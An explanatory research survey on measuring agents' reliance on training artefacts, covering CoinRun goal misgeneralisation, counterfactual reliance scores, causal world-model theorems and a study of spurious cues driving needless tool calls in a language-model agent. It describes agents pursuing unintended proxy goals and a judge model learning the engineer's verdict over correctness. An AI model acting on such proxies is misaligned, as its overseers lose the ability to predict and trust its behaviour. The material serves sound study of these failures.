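# Measuring how much an agent's decisions depend on features of its training setting

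## What does it mean for an agent to depend on its training setting?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its situation, takes an action and then observes the result. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error. The designers attach a number, the reward, to the outcomes they want, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The result is a policy, which turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its actions. Here, the policy is a trained neural network. A policy can earn a high reward by responding to a feature that accompanied success only in the training setting. In a different setting, it may keep responding to that feature even when doing so no longer leads to success. Researchers try to detect and measure this dependence in game-playing agents, robot controllers and language models.

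A well-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test how agents perform on levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character touches an obstacle, collects the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

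Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from screen pixels on 100,000 computer-generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin, worth 10 points, lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and ran the agents without retraining them. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way.

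Moving the coin produced a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets. An input feature is a property of the situation that the agent observes, such as the coin's location or closeness to the end of the level. In training, these two features always went together. Closeness to the end was therefore a training artefact, which is a feature that goes with reward in training but may not elsewhere. A level with the coin in the middle is a conflict case, because an agent relying on the intended feature, the coin's location, would act differently there from one relying on the artefact.

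What counts as an artefact depends on what the designers intended. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only route to the gem ran through the line). It usually chose the object with the same colour as its training goal over the one with the same shape, which is a failure only if the designers wanted it to reach lines.

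A CoinRun character that merely runs to the right will bump into many coins, so an agent's collection rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that cycled randomly among rightward moves did so in 55.50%. They think it plausible that the gap reflects the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper promotes a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, and its figures are not directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues (2022), who used a different baseline, a policy that could not see the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents reached the end without the coin less often than this baseline did, and some of that difference may reflect a weak response to the coin.

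A run to the end of the level also doesn't show which artefact drives the policy. The agent might be heading right, or it might be heading for the tall wall where the coin used to lie. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. Every time the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right (n = 114), which suggests that the policy depends on direction rather than the wall. The same network also outputs a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training but does not choose actions. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy and the critic thus depended on different artefacts, so anyone who examined only the critic would have misjudged the policy.

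The dependence was fairly easy to weaken, at least in this game. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in up to 20% of the training levels. Changing just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training. Selected videos on the paper's website show the resulting agent collecting coins wherever they are, whereas an agent trained with coins only at the end runs there and stays until time expires. The dependence was harder to weaken in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed somewhere within a region around the top right corner, it kept using that location as a guide until the region was quite large.

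### Losing competence, or keeping it and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new setting simply because it no longer plays well. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the CoinRun image, which corrupts what the agent observes.

Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. During training, an expert bot accompanied it and took the correct route. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong route, the agent navigated as capably as before but followed the bot from one penalty to the next, even though its observations included the penalties. It accumulated a large negative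 score, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The misleading bot is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, so the network need not contain any representation of that goal. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could perform the task after a little further tuning. Without that condition, an agent that could not reach the coin at all might count as having the wrong goal.

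Langosco and colleagues give a more formal test, which compares two probabilities for a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from one run. P(τ | agent) is the probability of τ if the policy is pursuing some reward function, averaged over many candidate reward functions. P(τ | device) is the probability of τ under a fixed rule that links observations to actions without any goal, averaged over many such rules. The policy exhibits goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average, P(τ | agent) > P(τ | device).

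They tried the test on artificial trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. It gave 0.0674 for paths from a policy that could follow only one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The definition therefore sorts clear cases correctly. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and for the CoinRun agents they relied on observed behaviour instead.

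### Why the training reward cannot show the difference

While the coin lies at the right-hand end, an agent following "reach the coin" makes the same moves and earns the same 10 points as one following "reach the end", so a perfect training score is equally good evidence for either description of the policy. Shah and colleagues note more generally that two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which of them training produces depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to reach some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn to follow an artefact instead of the intended feature when the artefact is simpler or supplies more frequent feedback. Their agent for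 a maze of keys and chests fits this expectation. It earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that a few conflict cases in training may not be enough to rule out a policy that follows the artefact instead of the intended goal. Suppose the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that are conflict cases. On every other level, a policy that follows the artefact perfectly also gets the best possible score under the intended goal. On a conflict case it loses at most 1, so its average loss is at most α. Training never reaches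 the exact optimum in practice, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average score is within a small margin ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, the artefact-following policy is acceptable. With a margin of 0.01, conflict cases could make up 1% of training and a policy that ignores the intended goal would still be accepted. The theorem establishes only that such a policy is possible. How likely training is to find it depends on inductive bias, which the proof doesn't cover.

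Their experiments suggest that this is a real possibility. They built three maze tasks and varied the share of conflict cases from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of the tasks, standard training on a fixed mixture of levels produced goal misgeneralisation until conflict cases made up about 10% of the mixture. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the earlier CoinRun result showed that 2% prevents the failure, which is somewhat stronger than the original claim of great improvement. Either way, the CoinRun figure does not carry over to other tasks.

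A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains the information needed to distinguish that goal from the right one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. Shields earned no reward, but collecting them made sense because monsters were almost always present during those steps. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included monster-free stretches, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

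### Which parts of the situation can shift

"Distribution shift" covers many different changes, and a policy that withstands one may fail under another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides a single step of interaction into five parts, each of which can change independently. The examples in the table apply this scheme to CoinRun.

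| Part | What it determines | A possible change in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The layout when a level begins | The coin lies in the middle |
| Observations | How a given state appears to the agent | The image has a different contrast |
| Policy implementation | How the trained network produces actions when it runs | The network runs at lower numerical precision |
| Dynamics | What follows from an action in a given state | The character can pass through the end wall |
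| Reward | What a given outcome earns | The coin no longer earns points |

The moved coin belongs under the starting state because Wibowo and colleagues count any layout fixed at the beginning of an episode as part of that state. They also define a shift more strictly than ordinary usage does. The rule generating some part of the interaction must itself change, and new data alone are not enough. The shield-collecting agent is hard to classify under this definition because apples, shields and monsters obeyed the same rules throughout, and largely the agent's own success led it into unfamiliar situations.

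The distinction between parts matters in practice. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate earlier benchmark results for a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, whose policy scored 5,751 under its training conditions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the robot's observations cut the score to 901, a loss of 84%. Noise of the same size in its actions, which they treat as a change in dynamics, cut the score to 3,790, a loss of 34%. Equal amounts of noise may not be equally severe disturbances, so the comparison does not rank the two parts by importance, but it suggests that a claim of robustness should name the part the researchers varied.

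### Tools for looking inside a policy

Moving the coin worked as a test because the researchers already suspected that position mattered. For most policies, nobody has a complete list of candidate artefacts. According to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predicting an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history and its behaviour in training is still an open problem. One response is to examine the network itself. A network's internal activity is the set of numerical values its units take on as it processes an observation. A learned feature is a pattern in that activity that responds to some property of the situation, such as one that strengthens as the agent nears the end wall.

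Attribution calculates how much each part of a network's input, or each of its internal units, contributed to its output. For an image, the result is a map of the pixels that mattered most. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property, such as the coin's position, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the policy may not use it.

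Other methods intervene on the network and observe how its behaviour changes. Ablation removes or blanks a feature or component to see what depended on it. Activation patching replaces some of the internal activity in one run with activity from another. For instance, a researcher could copy activity from a level with the coin on the left into a run with the coin on the right and check whether the agent's actions change. Steering adds a chosen direction (a fixed set of numbers, one for each unit) to the internal activity to push behaviour a particular way.

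All of these methods require choosing what to examine or alter, and individual units are often a poor choice because a single unit may respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few of the thousands of features it has learned. They can then inspect those features for recognisable meanings, and use ablation or steering to test whether the policy acts on them.

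## How is dependence on a feature defined and put into numbers?

A policy's dependence on a feature is how much its action probabilities change, on average, when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. To measure it, a researcher makes two versions of a situation that differ only in that feature (a counterfactual pair), runs the policy on both, and averages the change in action probabilities over many situations. Ablation, patching and steering also involve changing something and recording how the agent's behaviour responds.

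Let π(a | x, v) be the probability that the policy chooses action a when the feature has the value v and x describes the rest of the situation. Changing the feature from v to v′ then gives

reliance = average over x of ½ Σₐ |π(a | x, v) − π(a | x, v′)|

The sum runs over the available actions, which for a language-model agent might include a call to an external tool. Halving it keeps the result between 0, where the change makes no difference, and 1, where the policy switches to entirely different actions. With only two actions, the formula gives the size of the change in the probability of either one. The absolute value prevents opposite effects from cancelling. For example, a policy that heads towards a wall on half the levels and away from it on the rest depends heavily on the wall, but its signed changes would average to zero.

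The definition has the same form as the average treatment effect, a standard quantity in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]. Y is the outcome, E denotes an average, and do(X = 1) means that someone sets X to 1 instead of observing that it equals 1. For reliance, X is the feature and Y is the agent's action.

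Setting a feature and observing it give different results when a hidden common cause links that feature to another. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both follow from the sun and the daily pattern of human activity, and neither causes the other. If the car brakes more by day, comparing its daytime and night-time driving cannot show whether it is responding to the light or to the other cars, but darkening a scene without changing the traffic can.

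### Two agents with the same training score

A simplified coin game makes the difference concrete. An agent stands in a corridor and moves left or right. The variable *coin* is +1 if the coin lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left, and *wall* gives the side of a tall wall in the same way. The designers want the agent to move towards the coin, and in training the coin and the wall are always on the same side. The agent's policy is

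P(right) = sigmoid(a × coin + b × wall)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and a and b are weights that the agent acquired in training.

Suppose one agent has weights a = 1 and b = 3, so it mostly follows the wall, while another has a = 3 and b = 1, so it mostly follows the coin. When both objects are on the right, each agent moves right with probability sigmoid(4) = 0.982. Flipping the wall to the left reduces this probability to sigmoid(−2) = 0.119 for the first agent, a drop of 0.863, and to sigmoid(2) = 0.881 for the second, a drop of 0.101. Each agent's change is the same size when the coin is on the left, so these drops are also the agents' average reliance on the wall.

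| | Wall-led agent (1, 3) | Coin-led agent (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct move when coin and wall agree | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Probability of a correct move when they conflict | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Reliance on the wall | 0.863 | 0.101 |
| Reliance on the coin | 0.101 | 0.863 |
| Probability of a correct move when half of cases conflict | 0.551 | 0.931 |

Observing the agents in training would not reveal this difference. Both move right with probability 0.982 when the wall is on the right and 0.018 when it is on the left. Subtracting gives an association between choice and wall of 0.964 for both agents, which overstates the coin-led agent's reliance on the wall more than ninefold.

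Reliance also differs from the weight b. An agent with a = 10 and b = 3 gives the wall the same weight as the wall-led agent does, but flipping the wall changes its probability of moving right by less than 0.001 because the coin's term is much larger. If the coin is hidden, so that *coin* is 0, flipping the wall changes the probability by 0.905. A measurement of reliance therefore applies only to the situations the researcher averaged over, and a feature that looks unimportant in them can strongly affect decisions when a stronger one is missing.

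### Why error gaps and probes measure something else

Researchers can also look for dependence by comparing worst-group error with average error. They sort test cases into groups, here those where coin and wall agree and those where they conflict, and subtract the average error rate from the error rate in the worst group. The wall-led agent errs in 1.8% of agreeing cases and 88.1% of conflict cases. If 1% of the test cases are conflict cases, its average error is 2.7% and the gap is 85.4 percentage points. If half are conflict cases, the gap falls to 43.1 points, even though the policy and its reliance on the wall have not changed. For this agent, the gap is 0.863 × (1 − q), where q is the share of conflict cases.

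The gap measures actual failures, and a researcher can compute it from naturally occurring cases without editing them. But this requires knowing the correct action in every case, which measuring reliance does not, and the gap can have causes other than reliance. If levels with a displaced coin also contain more monsters, an agent that ignores the wall will still do worse on them. The gap can also be zero when reliance is not. Suppose walking and jumping would both reach the coin, and an agent chooses between them according to where the wall is. Flipping the wall changes the agent's action every time, but the agent makes no errors in either group.

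Probes raise a different difficulty, because a network can carry information that its policy ignores. If an agent has a = 4 and b = 0 but its internal activity still records the wall's position, a probe could read that position perfectly even though flipping the wall would not change what the agent does. Probes are even harder to interpret on training levels, where the coin and wall are always on the same side, so a probe trained to report the wall's side may be reading the coin's. The CoinRun agents seem to have carried information their policy did not use, since their critic responded to the end wall while their policy did not.

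To show that a network uses the information a probe reads from it, a researcher has to change that information and check whether the network's output changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, discuss a GPT-style language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activity contained a readable representation of the board. When the researchers edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even for boards unlike any in its training data. This result is much stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than the fact that it can be read.

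### When a feature counts as a training artefact

High reliance on the wall becomes a fault only if the agent moves to a setting where the coin is no longer beside the wall. Whether a feature is a "training artefact" therefore depends on two settings, and diagnosing one requires measuring both how much the agent relies on the feature and how much the feature's link with reward changes between the settings. Fokoué's definition of a spurious feature includes the same comparison, since it requires the outcome's probability given the feature to differ between training and at least one other environment.

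In the coin game, a simple measure of the link is the share of cases in which the wall is on the coin's side. This share is 1 in training and 1 − q in a new setting where a share q of cases conflict, so the link weakens by q. The wall-led agent moves correctly with probability 0.982 − 0.863q, its training accuracy minus its reliance times the drop in the link. At q = 0.5 this is 0.551, little better than chance. The coin-led agent's accuracy falls by only 0.101q, to 0.931 at q = 0.5.

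If either quantity is zero, there is no loss. The multiplication is exact only because each agent loses the same amount whenever the wall is flipped. For a real policy, a researcher would need to average the effect over the cases where the link breaks. A high reliance score from ordinary levels may predict little if the link breaks mainly on levels where the agent responds differently.

The link between a feature and reward can also depend on whose behaviour generated the data. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives the example of learning that a rooster's crow predicts sunrise, which works until the learner moves somewhere without roosters. The paper also describes a small artificial environment in which two features can predict a reward. The first is slightly noisy but works wherever the reward occurs.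 The second is perfect in an easily reached state but fails in a state that requires a run of n correct choices. An agent acting at random reaches the difficult state with a probability that shrinks roughly as 1/2ⁿ, so the second feature looks like the better predictor in its data. An agent that deliberately heads for the difficult state collects data that show the second feature failing.

Volodin and colleagues look for the model of the environment with the lowest error under the worst data-gathering policy. Ding and colleagues similarly score each policy by its lowest expected return as the distribution of the hidden common cause varies within set limits. Both standards guard against links that look reliable only because the data are narrow. Neither directly measures reliance on a feature, because a poor worst-case score does not show which feature caused it.

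### Features that never separate in training

In the coin game, coin and wall always have the same value during training, so only the sum of their weights matters, and all agents with a + b = 4 behave identically in that setting. No amount of training data can distinguish the weights (1, 3) from (3, 1) or (4, 0), and two training runs that differ only in their random seed could end with different weights that sum to 4. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

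Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a corresponding definition for goals. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that is optimal on those distributions, and pursuing the second goal elsewhere would score very badly by the first, then training may return an agent that pursues the second goal elsewhere. Like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this shows only that such an outcome is possible. Their example is a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, training cannot determine whether the system learns to predict correctness or the engineer's verdict, which differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

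Knowing exactly what an agent expects from each action in training may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. They give two causal models that predict the same results for each treatment in the training population but different results for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Working through the equations for these patients gives the treatments success rates of 20% and 80% under one model, and 80% and 40% under the other. A system that maximises recovery would choose opposite treatments depending on which model it had learned, and its past behaviour could not show which that was.

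How much an observer can predict depends on what they know about the shift. Bellot and colleagues show that if the shift sets a variable to a known value, an observer can sometimes rule out a decision from past behaviour, more readily if that value was common in training. They also prove that an observer who knows only that a variable's behaviour will change, and not how, can never rule out any decision. Their analysis assumes that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training and that every combination of values has some chance of appearing in the data. The second assumption fails if, for example, a coin is always next to a wall in training.

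The remedy is to test the agent on levels unlike those in training, such as one with the coin on the right and the wall on the left. But training did not constrain how the network responds to such levels, and it may react to their unfamiliarity. Suppose the wall-led agent actually computes coin + 3 × wall + 2 × (1 − coin × wall). The last term is zero whenever coin and wall agree, as they always do in training. When they conflict, it adds 4, which pushes the agent to the right. With the coin on the right and the wall on the left, the agent therefore moves right with probability 0.881, exactly like the coin-led agent. But in the mirror-image level, with the coin on the left and the wall on the right, it still moves right, with probability 0.998. A researcher who tested only the first kind of conflict would report that the agent relies little on the wall.

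It therefore helps to vary a feature in several ways and to keep the edited situations plausible. In related work on robust training, Ding and colleagues note that uniform noise around each observation does not match how conditions really vary, whereas changing the hidden cause can produce unusual but possible situations, such as heavy traffic at night. However, the most natural inputs are often those in which the features still occur together, which makes their effects harder to separate.

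### What a robust agent must have learned

Following Richens and Everitt, Friedl and colleagues define an agent more broadly, as a map from shifts in the environment to the policies the agent would follow under them. A trained network that receives no information about the shift follows the same policy every time, but a more adaptable agent may change its policy. Friedl and colleagues imagine a system that answers questions about the weather and learns that a station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable system would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from other measurements or from usual conditions. It would rely less on the gauge because the readings no longer tracked the actual wind, so anyone reporting a reliance score needs to state the shift under which it holds.

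Richens and Everitt ask what such an agent must know to do well under many shifts. They describe the environment as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's decision and its utility (a numerical score) are two of the variables. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value, shifting it by a constant amount or reversing it. One of their examples is moving an object in a game. They also allow random mixtures of interventions. The agent's regret under a shift is how far its policy's expected utility falls below that of the best policy for the shifted environment.

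Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to almost all decision tasks that meet its assumptions. If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. If its regret is never more than δ, they yield an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. This model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

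Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses a thermostat to show what robustness requires. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it responds to a falling temperature by cooling the room further. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent has to track what each mechanism does.

The proof works by finding the point at which an agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent cannot see the coin, moves left or right, and scores 1 if the coin is there. The coin is normally on the right with probability p. A researcher tells the agent that, with probability α, the coin will be placed on the left regardless. Moving right then earns (1 − α)p on average and moving left earns 1 − (1 − α)p, so an optimal agent switches to the left when (1 − α)p = ½. If it switches at α = 0.375, the researcher can infer from the agent's choices alone that p = 0.5/0.625 =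 0.8. Richens and Everitt repeat this step with different mixtures until they have every probability and causal link. They tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This holds for labelling an image but not for running through a CoinRun level, where each move changes what comes next. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment.
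- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If one policy were best everywhere, the agent could succeed without learning anything about its surroundings.
- The researcher knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and keeps its regret low under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to an unannounced shift is harder, so any knowledge that a known shift requires is also necessary for an unknown one.

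*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the requirement of uniformly low regret to a limit on average regret, and it allows policies that choose at random. It still derives the same kind of causal knowledge, about the effects of interventions. Deriving knowledge of what would have happened in a particular past case had the agent acted differently requires further assumptions.

The theorem is most useful for diagnosing an agent when applied in reverse. If an agent's choices imply a badly wrong causal model, the agent must have substantial regret under at least one of the shifts. The wall-led agent fits this pattern. Where the coin and wall always conflict, following the coin is always correct, so the wall-led agent has a regret of 0.881.

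The theorem cannot certify that an agent is free of artefacts, because it assumes the robustness that a diagnostic is supposed to establish. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up that Richens and Everitt co-authored, acknowledges that assuming low regret under interventions amounts to assuming a causal world model. High training scores don't show that this assumption holds, because training usually covers a small fraction of the possible shifts.

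The theorem also does not guarantee that a probe would find the causal model inside the network. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policies contain the same information as the model, but Levine notes that this leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents it internally. Even an agent with a perfect model may still use a proxy. In one of Richens and Everitt's causal graphs, a variable that does not directly affect utility is still relevant to the decision because it indicates the state of another variable that does. Similarly, an ideal coin-seeker that could not see the coin would follow the wall as long as the two stayed together, so an agent could place some reliance on the wall and still fully understand the game.

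The most serious limitation for studying goal misgeneralisation is that the researcher must already know the agent's goal, which is exactly what is in doubt. Levine explains that behaviour alone cannot reveal both the goal and the world model without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two produce the same actions. An agent that runs past the coin might want the coin and expect to find it by the wall, or it might just want to reach the wall. A practical obstacle is that the reconstruction assumes unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy under each intervention. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments a researcher would need when each one yields only a single sampled action.

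## What happens when one feature is changed and the rest held fixed?

Researchers can measure reliance with counterfactual pairs without understanding the agent's internal network, because they need only the agent's inputs and outputs. They choose a candidate feature, such as a tag at the top of a prompt, and compare how often the agent makes a particular choice, such as calling a tool, when the feature is present and when it is absent. They then repeat the comparison with an untrained copy of the agent and with a copy trained without the feature.

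The two extra comparisons matter because a tag can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the training under study. The text a language model first learns from includes certain tags near code or web pages, so the model may react to them before any further training. Training can also make an agent more likely to use a tool in general. Only the part of the effect that neither comparison agent shows is evidence that the agent learned to rely on the tag.

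### Needless web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test, with both extra comparisons, on a language-model agent. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They then trained it by reinforcement learning for 30 steps on 1,000 questions, rewarding only correct final answers. Half of the questions were factual, where web search helps, and half were mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, where running code helps.

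In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. Three of the cues had some association with searching, and the researchers added these to the factual questions: a tag imitating a web index label (WEB_INDEX), a tag reading REFERENCE, and an instruction to put the final answer between special markers, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. None of the cues carried any information about whether a question required a search.

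The researchers then added the same cues to mathematics problems, where searching does not help. The problems came from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems that the agent had not trained on. The table gives the share of problems on which the agent searched. The last column gives the effect of the same cue on an agent trained the same way but without cues.

| Cue and test set | Searches with cue | Searches without cue | Difference (points) | Difference for agent trained without cues |
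|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB_INDEX, GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 | 1.4 |
| WEB_INDEX, DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 | −0.3 |
| REFERENCE, GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 | 1.4 |
| REFERENCE, DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Answer format, GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Answer format, DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 | 1.5 |

For the untrained model, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 0.4 points. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from training with the cue.

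Yang and colleagues average signed changes, unlike the definition of reliance, so opposite effects could cancel in their result. Any cancellation was small, because the agent searched on only 0.9% of GSM8K problems without the WEB_INDEX tag, and the tag could have suppressed searches by at most 0.9 points. The reliance score for the decision to search must therefore lie between 39.2 and 41.0 points.

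Checking only the final answers could have missed this dependence. On DeepMath, the WEB_INDEX tag increased searches by 19.9 points, while accuracy barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.4%. The agent can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem, and a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage this. Accuracy fell more in other cases. For example, the answer-format instruction cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%. That drop is larger than the 9.5-point rise in searches, so the searches may not account for all of it. The instruction also tells the agent how to write its answer, so adding it is a less isolated change than adding a tag.

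### When the agent learned the shortcut

The opposite arrangement had little effect. Yang and colleagues added three code-related cues to the mathematics problems in training: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script and a tag reading CODE. They then checked whether these cues led the agent to run Python needlessly on factual questions. On one test set, the script line increased Python use by 5.2 points, compared with 3.4 points in the untrained model and 4.1 points in the agent trained without cues, so training with the cues seems to explain little of the increase.

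Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the agent learned each task. Its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They suggest that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it can use that tool reliably. Weaker code-related cues could also explain the contrast, so the researchers swapped the cues between tasks.

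Search-related cues on the mathematics problems produced no clear increase in Python use, as the proposed explanation predicts. Code-related cues on the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned that task well. This second result shows that the effect depended on the cue's existing association with the tool as well as on the agent's competence. The 3.5-point figure may slightly understate the effect, since the same cue reduced searches by 2.2 points in the agent trained without cues. Adjusting for this gives an effect of 5.7 points, which is still far below that of the WEB_INDEX tag.

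The competence explanation rests on one task the agent learned and one it did not. The tasks also differ in subject matter and in the tool they require, so either difference could explain the result. A stronger test would train the agent until it also improved at mathematics, then check whether the code-related cues began to work.

The researchers also varied how reliably the answer-format cue indicated a factual question. When every question carrying the cue was factual, the cue increased searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points when 90% of those questions were factual and 11.7 points at 80%, but it vanished at 70%. The increases of 1.4 points at 60% and 2.1 points at 50% give a rough idea of the noise. The shortcut persisted when a fifth of the questions with the cue were exceptions, whereas exceptions in 2% of levels greatly improved the behaviour of the CoinRun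 agents. Yang and colleagues tested this threshold with only one cue and one random seed per condition, and leave open whether it holds for other cues or longer training.

### Penalising needless calls

The researchers removed the shortcut by changing the reward. During training, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and each tool call and judged whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. For each call judged unnecessary, the agent lost 0.5 points, half the reward for a correct answer.

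With this penalty, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, with or without a cue. Yang and colleagues report that its accuracy matched or exceeded that of the agent trained without cues. This holds on GSM8K, but on DeepMath problems with the WEB_INDEX tag the penalised agent scored 55.2%, compared with 59.0% for the agent trained without cues. The penalty results also cover only mathematics, where an agent that never searched would look perfect, so they do not show whether the agent still searched for facts when it needed to.

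Yang and colleagues describe their setting as synthetic and call for tests at larger scale and with naturally occurring training data. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can create this kind of dependence in a small model after brief training. It doesn't show how common such dependence is in deployed agents, whose training data contain many weaker, overlapping cues.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

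Yang and colleagues knew which cues to test because they had planted them, but the Atari game Pong contains one that nobody planted. The player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past a computer-controlled opponent, whose paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle.

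Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem after building agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree, a branching series of simple comparisons. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers think the paddle may have been a more reliable signal than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen.

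To check this reading, the opponent was made invisible but kept playing. The agents with readable decisions dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary neural networks trained on the screen's pixels.

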